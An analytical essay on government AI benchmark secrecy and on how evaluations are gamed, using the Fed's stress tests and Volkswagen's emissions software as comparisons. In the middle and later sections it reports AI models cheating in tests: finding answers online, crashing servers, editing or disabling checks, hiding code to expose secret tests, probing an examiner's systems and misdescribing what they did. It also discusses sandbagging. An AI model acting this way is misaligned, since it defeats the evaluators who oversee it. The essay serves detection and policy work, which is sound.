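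That seems the wrong priority for the public, which has more use for a warning about a particular model than for guidance on testing. The centre can report results on private questions without publishing the questions, as it did in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave scores on public and non-public benchmarks, including one the centre had built itself. Some attackers might have learned from the scores which model to download, but anyone could have learned much the same by running the public tests.

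British testers get more of their findings published. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with the Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute has far more money and staff, which may explain part of the difference. But its example suggests that a government can allow some findings to be published without losing developers' cooperation. However, the developers publish these documents themselves, so a government that relies on them lets the companies decide what the public reads.

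### How the Federal Reserve handled the same problem

Banking regulators have argued about disclosure for much longer. Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests the largest American banks against an imaginary recession. Since 2020 the result has directly affected how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is money from a bank's owners that can absorb losses. The Fed's models estimate how far a bank's capital would fall as a share of its assets, weighted by risk. If the share falls from 12% to 9%, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth another 0.5%, it must hold a buffer of 3.5% on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of weighted assets, an error of half a percentage point in the models' estimate would change the requirement by $5 billion.

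For years the Fed published the recession scenario, the minimum and each bank's results, but withheld the full models that turned the scenario into losses. It gave several reasons in a 2019 policy. Banks that knew the models could change their holdings to get a better result without reducing their real risk. They might all buy the assets for which the models projected low losses, and then all suffer from the same shock. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank would miss the same risks.

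The same policy gave banks more information about the Fed's models without disclosing them in full. The Fed began to publish more detail about its equations, and it also published loss rates for groups of similar loans and invented loan portfolios with the losses its models predicted for them. These portfolios resemble the sample questions an AI Administrator might publish.

The banks wanted the Fed to publish more about its stress test. They complained that they couldn't plan their capital properly, and that models with such large legal effects should go through public comment. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on changes to the test, citing the changing legal landscape, and banking and business groups sued it the next day. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the full models and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models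 before using them. It argued that this would make the test more accountable and that public comments would improve it. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, warning that the changes would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed left the banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

To guard against gaming, the Fed's proposal would also test banks' holdings as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, and publish the draft scenarios in October. A bank would then see the draft too late to rearrange its holdings for that year's test, though it would still know the Fed's models. An AI Administrator could similarly take a secure copy of a model before publishing any questions, though it would need new questions for the next model.

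Secrecy also protected the Fed's models less well than it seemed to. In 2015 the researchers Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that the losses the Fed projected for banks in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those it projected in 2014. A bank could therefore predict much of its next result from its last one, without seeing the models. A classified threshold that officials apply to one AI model after another would have the same weakness.

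The comparison doesn't support publishing an AI test's questions, because gaming is much easier for developers than for banks. A bank that tunes its holdings to the test has to buy and sell real assets, which costs money and leaves records. A developer can easily train a model to fail 500 known questions without making it any less dangerous. The comparison does support publishing the method and the threshold. Even at its most secretive, the Fed told banks and the public far more about its test than the US government has told anyone outside about its AI benchmarking.

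### Weighing secrecy against openness

The government says that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, which is plausible for some of the material. The classified questions may draw on real intrusions, and the threshold may hint at which attacks the country can't yet stop. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece, argues that targeted restrictions could protect such details without hiding the whole process, and that there is no good reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Security officials might reply that an enemy could combine harmless facts to work out a secret one. That is a fair reason to review each fact before publication, but the same argument could be used to withhold everything forever.

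The other main argument for secrecy is that developers could game a published benchmark. This is a good reason to hide the questions from them, but a much weaker reason to hide the framework. The companies in the voluntary scheme have a motive to cheat, and they presumably have to know most of what is in the framework already. Hiding it from everyone else mainly disadvantages outside researchers and the companies that officials haven't invited.

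Developers also have secrets to protect, and may refuse to take part if the government might publish their customer lists or details of unreleased products. This is a decent reason to withhold the names in the 28 messages about trusted partners, at least until the partners agree to disclosure, but it doesn't justify withholding the rules officials used to choose the partners.

One argument for publishing the rules is the risk of favouritism, a concern of Protect Democracy's that Allen (2026) sets out in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He writes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and is now choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access. If the rules are public, a company can at least show that officials treated it differently from a competitor, although publishing them doesn't stop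 anyone from applying them unfairly. Officials can fairly reply that the scheme is voluntary, but the restrictions on models in June make it hard to see it as purely voluntary.

TecnoAndroid points out that when a model does damage after its release, as OpenAI's did at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, outsiders can't tell whether the government used an outdated test, never finished its review or skipped some checks. Officials should care about this too. The government could investigate in secret and fix the problem, but other governments and companies that made the same mistake would learn nothing from it.

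Secret tests can still get outside scrutiny. Specialists with security clearances could check the questions for errors, and an independent body could confirm that officials followed their own method. These checks would help, but the government would choose who gets a clearance, and the reviewers couldn't show the public their evidence. If the government publishes its method, critics it would never have chosen can look for mistakes too.

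The best arrangement is probably a public method with private questions. For the invented cyber test it might look like this:

| Part of the test | What to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A general list, without naming particular targets | Before testing starts |
| Method | Everything except the exact prompts and tools | Before testing starts |
| Sample tasks | 20 questions picked at random and removed from the test | Before testing starts |
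| Threshold | The number and the reasons for it | Before testing starts, and whenever it changes |
| Scores | Broad bands, such as 50–60%, with exact figures for the developer only | When the model is released, or sooner if the public needs a warning |
| Full task set | All the questions except those that would still help an attacker | When the test is retired |

Publishing the threshold is the most debatable of these. It makes careful cheating easier, and the Administrator would have to look harder at any model that scored just below 60%. But a secret threshold lets officials change the rule for one company without anyone noticing, and developers would gradually work it out through repeated use. Exact scores matter less to the public, since 57% and 59% would mean much the same to a hospital. Giving a developer its exact score lets it dispute a mistake, and the Administrator could limit how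 much this reveals by scoring each model only once or twice.

The table would need changes for chemical and biological tests, where the Administrator might replace the random samples with harmless questions and never release most of the real ones. Outside critics would then have very little chance to find faulty questions, so the Administrator would have to spend more on cleared experts to check them.

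## How can a benchmark be gamed?

Gaming a benchmark means changing a model's score without a matching change in the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers usually want a higher score, but on a government test for dangerous capabilities they may want a lower one, to avoid extra duties or a delayed release.

The direction of the error matters because it determines who is harmed. If test questions get into a model's training data by accident, its score goes up, and the Administrator may regulate a harmless model. Because this is expensive, the developer has a strong reason to investigate and complain. If a developer deliberately lowers a model's score, a dangerous model escapes regulation, and hardly anyone who knows has a reason to report it.

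Not every developer will want a low score, though, because companies also sell their models' skills. A security firm will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws, and OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the hacking test ExploitBench in its launch announcement. The formal consequences of "covered" status under Executive Order 14409 are also mild, so developers have much less reason to hide a capability than they would under a law that could stop a release.

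Most of the evidence on gaming comes from tests on which developers want high scores. That evidence is still useful to an Administrator, because several of the same tricks would also work for lowering scores.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can easily happen by accident. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which contains published benchmarks, often with the answers.

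One way to detect whether a model has memorized test questions is to show it the beginning of each question and see whether it can complete the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest correctly for 54.6% of them, far more often than a good mathematician could by guessing. Two other models did so for 21.2% and 3.8%. Given only the first 40%, Qwen still completed 39.2% of the problems. It also solved 63.8% of the problems when shown only the first 80% of each.

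The problem can spread from one developer to another. Many companies take a "base model" that someone else has trained on general text and train it further for their own purposes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks across 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. When the leaked questions earned no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A company that builds on such a model inherits the contamination and may not know it.

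The effect of contamination on scores varies a lot between benchmarks. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined the ten best entries on two tests of fixing software bugs and recalculated their scores without the contaminated tasks. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which is generally harder. The average fall on Multi-SWE-bench was about 20% for easy tasks and 40% for medium ones, which *BenchChecker* takes as a sign that models rely more on memory when the bugs are harder.

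This fits poorly with an argument by Esposito and Zhang, who expect contamination to affect mainly easy questions, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies circulate. That is plausible for questions written specially for a test, but the bugs in these two tests come from real projects, where the fix for a difficult bug is as public as the fix for an easy one. A leaked answer also helps most with a problem the model couldn't have solved alone. An Administrator who builds a cyber test from old, well-documented flaws should therefore not assume that the hardest questions are the least contaminated.

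Contamination could also affect the basket of benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU. It includes SWE-bench Verified and problems from the same collection as MATH-500.

It is much harder to show that a developer contaminated a model on purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The paper says this behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes too far. The arrangement gave outsiders a good reason to distrust o3's FrontierMath score, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

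### Training on near-copies

Developers usually remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching strings of words. This misses reworded questions. Suppose one of the 500 cyber questions contains a program that copies a user's name into a space too small to hold it. The search would miss a training example that has the same flaw but uses street addresses instead of names, and that example could still teach the model the answer.

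In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much near-copies of benchmark questions in training data raise scores. They searched the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, for items equivalent to benchmark questions. They then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models further on near-copies, some found in the search and others synthetic. At realistic rates of contamination, near-copies could raise scores about as much as exact copies, or more. Questions that were only on similar subjects produced no such gain.

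The models also improved on questions from the same benchmark that the extra training hadn't covered. They didn't improve on related benchmarks, so they had apparently learned something specific to that test. This is a problem for a regulator that relies on secret questions. If the Administrator publishes 20 samples of the cyber test, a developer can write thousands of similar questions and train on them, which may make the 480 secret ones easier too.

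It is hard to say when this kind of training becomes gaming. A developer that trains a model on thousands of software bugs may be making it better at fixing bugs. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble the problems in SWE-bench. A reasonable check is whether the model also improves outside the benchmark.

Developers can game a benchmark by training a model on data that resembles the test. Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard run by LMArena, where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

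In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would be as large with human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically for one of the tests.

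### Many versions, one published score

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance makes each version's score vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best score among ten such versions will on average be about 3 points above their true level. A developer that wanted to stay out of a regulated group would instead report the worst score, which will on average be about 3 points too low.

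Singh and colleagues found that several companies could have done this. They combined records of 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They counted 27 unnamed versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta's appeared just before it released its Llama 4 models. Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

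How much the practice helps is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

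The live experiment by Singh and colleagues is better evidence. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is only chance. That is true, but a developer that can pick the luckier copy still benefits. LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score gradually falls to its proper level. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024,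 and that any developer could submit several versions. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply on social media did not address cherry-picking.

A government test with fixed questions doesn't keep receiving new votes. If the Administrator accepts one score and never tests the model again, a lucky or unlucky result stays on record.

Choosing the best version of a model to test is less of a problem if customers get that version. In April 2025, Meta announced that Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models, had scored 1,417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta had tested an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, as disclosed in the fine print. The public got a different version. The submission hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules, but LMArena said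 Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own policies. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom versions.

Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun may be biased, since he was leaving to start his own company and wasn't on good terms with Meta's management, but the fine print supports part of his account.

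A results table built this way describes a model that nobody can use. An official test needs to make sure that the version tested is the one the developer sells, since a developer could also send the regulator a weaker or more cautious version.

A less blatant trick is to run 20 benchmarks and publish the eight that make the model look good. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because they don't know which tests the company ran. Such selection matters most under laws such as California's SB 53, where a company could pick tests its model does badly on and truthfully report that the model failed them all.

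### Answers found during the test

A model whose training data doesn't contain the test answers can still find them if it has tools. Many cyber and coding tests run the model as an agent that works over many steps and can execute commands, read files and sometimes use the internet.

In late 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, used a language model to search the records of its past agent tests for cheating, and people checked each successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of the results for the centre, distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model gets information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task.

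The clearest examples of solution contamination came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. The player breaks into a system or examines files to find a secret string, called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. According to CAISI, OpenAI's GPT-5 found flags or walkthroughs online and used them to solve puzzles three times, and OpenAI's o3 did it once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software where the bug was already fixed. The testers had allowed internet access so that models could install the programs they needed. CAISI had also accidentally left a flag in a configuration file, and agents found it.

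Grader gaming was more common on the centre's private version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular known flaw in a server. Some tasks counted as solved when the server stopped responding. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't use the flaw but flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that wouldn't have repaired the software in real use. In one, it disabled the failing check.

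| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of test runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Crashed the server another way | 4.8% |

These shares are low, but they cover only successful cheating. Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. The records are also from 2025 or earlier, and the results from newer models are worse.

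The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to cheat in its cyber tests in July 2026. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them. Asking the models afterwards did little to identify cheating, because they often failed to mention what they had done or described it as allowed.

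One AISI test was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores.

Cutting off the internet would prevent some of this but make the test less realistic. AISI gives models internet access in at least some of its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

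Cheating can also make a result almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (how long a task, in human working hours, it completes half the time). METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

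| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly, when it may just have taken an easier route. Cheating can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, even though nobody intended that. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

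METR concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, based on other evidence that included benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating is harder to judge in cyber tests because some forms of it are themselves attacks. Crashing a hospital's server does harm whether or not the attacker used the intended flaw. But people were flooding servers with junk data long before language models existed, so GPT-4o's use of this method is little evidence of the more sophisticated skill the test was meant to measure. The Administrator should fail the model on that task and keep a separate record of what it did, because some behavior is relevant whatever the score, for example a model's attempt to break out of the test and into the examiner's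 computers.

### Scoring low on purpose

The best-documented precedent for a product behaving differently under an official test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 of them with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which a driver hardly moves in a laboratory. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

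The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the regulators had assumed that a car behaves the same way in a laboratory as it does on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by driving the cars on roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

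A model that sandbags, meaning that it scores below its true ability, is the AI equivalent of a car that is clean only in the laboratory. A developer could design a model to do this, or the model could do it without the developer's knowledge. In experiments, researchers have built models that do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge and normally on other tests. They have also seen some models underperform without being told to, when the context suggested that a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

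Models can also sometimes recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily cheating, but it could behave differently than it would in real use, and regulators can no longer assume that models are unable to tell the two apart.

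METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An Administrator therefore can't tell from a clean transcript alone whether a model is honest or good at hiding its misbehaviour.

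Low scores can also have innocent causes, such as refusals or safety filters. AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters because the developers treat it as a trusted partner. A developer that gave the regulator only the filtered version of its model would get a lower score without hiding anything.

Sandbagging by a model is in one respect harder to catch than Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The researchers could drive the cars on a real road, but nobody can let a model attack real hospitals to check its test score. Once a model is on sale, some of its many users will probably notice if it is good at something it failed in the official test, but by then it is too late to decide whether to release it.

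### Has a developer gamed a government test?

None of the cases above shows a developer deliberately gaming a government's AI test, whether to raise or lower its score. Meta submitted its tailored version of Maverick to a privately run leaderboard. CAISI and AISI did find cheating in government tests, but the models did the cheating, and neither body says that the developers wanted them to. On this evidence, the concern that a developer would sandbag to avoid regulation remains hypothetical.

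The lack of a known case of gaming isn't very reassuring. Few government tests have had consequences serious enough to give developers a reason to cheat, and the American tests that might have them are classified or unpublished. If a developer did succeed in lowering its model's score, the result would also look the same as a harmless model's.

The risk of being caught might make a large AI company hesitate to game a benchmark, but it might not be enough to stop it. Many employees would have to keep quiet, and a model that failed a cyber test but impressed paying customers with its hacking skills would attract attention. Volkswagen faced similar risks. Some of its engineers knew, competitors could take its cars apart, and the penalties were heavy, yet it sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests for about six years before regulators exposed it.

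## Which protections against gaming work?

Researchers designed most protections against gaming for ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores, so these protections mainly prevent scores that are too high. An Administrator testing for dangerous capabilities also has to catch scores that are too low, and has fewer good tools for that.

### Held-out tasks

CAISSI built a held-out software test called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) in a different programming language. The centre then runs the new version on hidden test cases and reports the percentage it passes.

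CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. It gives results on both PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test in which OpenAI found many faults. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which show roughly how much scores tend to vary by chance.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
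| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 80.1% ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% ± 1.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% ± 2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Perhaps GLM-5.2 had seen SWE-bench tasks in training. But Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and loses by 17 on the private one, so the two tests may simply measure different skills. (The assessment is dated 8 July 2026, a month after officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing such assessments, so the halt seems to have had at least one exception.)

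In its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) also used the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI calls this set and PortBench uncontaminated, but explains that "semi-private" means a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. These outsiders presumably include companies whose models have taken the test, so the claim seems more likely to be true of PortBench.

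Held-out tasks protect less against deliberately lowered scores than against inflated ones, because a developer that hasn't seen the 500 questions can still train its model to do badly on anything that looks like an exploit.

### NIST's blind tests

NIST's programme of held-out tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), separates the people who supply the tests from the people who supply the models. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July, a data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. NIST then publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the website names the organisation behind each entry. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled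 unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't an official secret.

NIST publishes its method but keeps the tasks private. One test asks models to interpret images from quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. NIST (2026) published the test's scoring formula and explained how four experts independently checked the labels, but withheld the 641 images. Critics can therefore look for mistakes in the formula, while developers can't train on the images.

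The programme has produced little evidence so far. The evaluation period began in August 2026, and mid-month NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open model from autumn 2025. On the quantum-dot test, the model gives three probabilities per image (no dot, one dot or two), and NIST calculates the average squared error. The example model's error was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.30. A program that ignored the images and always answered "one third each" would have an error of at most 0.22. On a genomics test, the model's average error rate was 56%, while a coin toss would give 50%. These results suggest that the model hadn't memorised the answers, but because it did worse than guessing, they are weak evidence on whether secrecy prevents gaming.

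AITE is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. None of its three tests covers a dangerous capability, and NIST warns that results may not carry over to new data and tasks. An Administrator could still copy the design. For example, a hospital might supply a replica of its network for a cyber test without showing the replica to an AI company. The road map doesn't expressly forbid companies from entering a model in a test built on their own data, so the Administrator would have to prevent that.

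### Comparing public and held-out scores

A held-out set can also help detect leaks from a public one. tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), a personal blog post, recommends building a second set that matches the public benchmark in kinds of tasks, difficulty and scoring, but uses only tasks created after the developer froze the model's training data. A model that does much better on the public set may have memorised some of it.

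Suppose a model scores 82% on 300 public tasks and 71% on 300 held-out ones. The gap is 11 points, and its standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/300 + 0.71 × 0.29/300), or about 3.4 points. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the held-out tasks might just be harder. To find out, the tester runs a reference model that is older than the public set and so can't have trained on it.

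| | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 82% | 71% | 11 points | 3.4 |
| Older reference model | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 4.0 |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 5 points | 5.3 |

The older model also scores 6 points lower on the held-out tasks, so they are probably harder. That leaves 5 points that leakage might explain. Combining the two models' errors gives a standard error of about 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +15 points. The comparison therefore neither shows a leak nor rules out a fairly large one.

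The calculation treats the four scores as independent samples, although both models answered the same tasks. If tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, some of the luck cancels out and the true error is below 5.3. Statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task can account for this. NIST tried such models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Jamison notes that this precision depends on the analyst specifying the statistical model correctly.

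More tasks would also help. With about 1,350 tasks in each set, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points, so a 5-point gap would just reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. For comparison, DualChem has only 600 tasks.

If a developer had trained its model to fail the public tasks, the model would score lower on them than on the held-out tasks. A score of 50% on the public tasks and 71% on harder held-out ones would be hard to explain any other way. The comparison can't detect a model that underperforms equally on both sets.

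### Marker strings

A tester can also put a long random string, often called a canary, into every copy of the benchmark. A developer can then search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If the developer doesn't do this, the tester can check the model for signs that it was trained on the string.

Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, so the tester compares the probability of the real marker string with those of, say, 999 random strings of the same length. If the model has never seen the marker, the marker has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The best-known marker belongs to BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests.

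tianpan.co acknowledges that anyone who wants to remove a marker from training data can do so, but argues that most contamination is accidental. That may be true, but a regulator mostly worries about the deliberate kind. Accidents can also get past a marker. Someone who copies 20 questions into an online forum will probably leave the string behind, and a reworded question won't contain it. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a developer may not provide.

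A negative result means very little, and a positive result is ambiguous because the model may have seen the string in an article about the benchmark. An Administrator should use markers anyway because they are so easy to add.

### Fresh tasks

Each time a tester uses a task, more people may see it, so an Administrator can rotate tasks or write new ones. Drawing tasks at random from a large bank gives limited protection. If the Administrator draws 500 of 2,000 cyber tasks for each test, a developer that recorded the tasks from five tests would on average have seen 76% of the bank (1 − 0.75⁵). Retiring every task after one use would be safer, but experts would then have to write 500 new ones for each test.

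Software can generate tasks much more cheaply, for example by changing the names, numbers and layout in an existing program. But training on these near-copies can also raise scores, so a generator has to vary the reasoning a task requires, which is much harder than varying its wording.

Cyber tests have an advantage here, because people keep finding new flaws in real software. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on OpenAI's version, which uses newer flaws. That might partly be because it had memorised some of the older flaws, or the newer ones might just be harder. Only a comparison with a model older than both sets could begin to tell these explanations apart.

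When new tasks replace old ones, the threshold has to be adjusted. CAISI already uses a simple version of item response theory that could help. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. If several models have attempted both old and new tasks, the tester can estimate how much harder the new ones are and adjust the threshold. However, if old tasks have leaked, they will seem easier than they are, and the adjustment will be wrong.

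### Choosing the suite before seeing the results

Testers can also distort results by reporting only the benchmarks that support their view. An agency can prevent this by committing to its set of benchmarks in advance. CAISI says it did so for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, and that it didn't choose benchmarks based on results. That matters when an American agency reports that a Chinese model is worse than its developer claims.

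But CAISI's report doesn't cite a dated record of the commitment that outsiders could check. The evaluation used nine benchmarks, and so did the GLM-5.2 assessment two months later, but with ExploitBench in place of ARC-AGI-2. There may be a good reason for the change, but without a dated record, nobody outside the centre can tell whether CAISI made it before or after getting the scores.

An agency can commit to a secret test suite by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from the suite's file. Outsiders can't work out the questions from the string, but changing even one question would change the string. When the agency retires the test, it publishes the file, and anyone can check that the file produces the same string.

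The commitment should also cover the threshold, the harness, the number of attempts and the rules for dropping a faulty task. Otherwise a tester could choose between average accuracy and best-of-three after seeing the results. A commitment like this protects developers from an Administrator who might adjust the scoring in either direction, but it doesn't stop a developer from contaminating a model or training it to fail.

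### Reading the transcripts

CAISSI looks for cheating during a test by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system behind the findings that Hamin and Edelman summarised. Three language models read each transcript, along with the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each one rates its confidence that the tested model cheated, from 1 to 10, and identifies the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

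CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre first made its reviewers flag cases too readily, because people could dismiss false alarms but couldn't recover cases that nobody had flagged. Showing the reviewers the intended solutions made them significantly more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where a legitimate solution can look very strange.

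The centre also changed its tests to make cheating harder. Coding tests now run offline, while cyber tests let models install software and visit approved sites. It rewrote some unclear rules too. The old CVE-Bench instructions forbade models to look up any additional details about a flaw, although the testers thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new rules allow this and count crashing the server without using the intended flaw as a failure. Clear rules make comparisons fairer, because a model that followed an ambiguous instruction would otherwise lose to one that ignored it.

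Restoring the original test files before marking a solution is a safeguard with a particularly good record. The scoring software for SWE-bench Verified does this. CAISI found that five models had edited the test files, with o4-mini doing so eight times, and none of the edits helped. Testers can also add hidden checks to catch programs that work only for the examples the model has seen.

Transcript review can miss things, and CAISI acknowledges that its own tool may have missed some. Letting outsiders read transcripts helps. SWE-bench publishes its records, and when people discovered that models could find answers in the projects' edit histories, others went back and measured the effect on the leaderboard. An Administrator with a secret test could share transcripts for a sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

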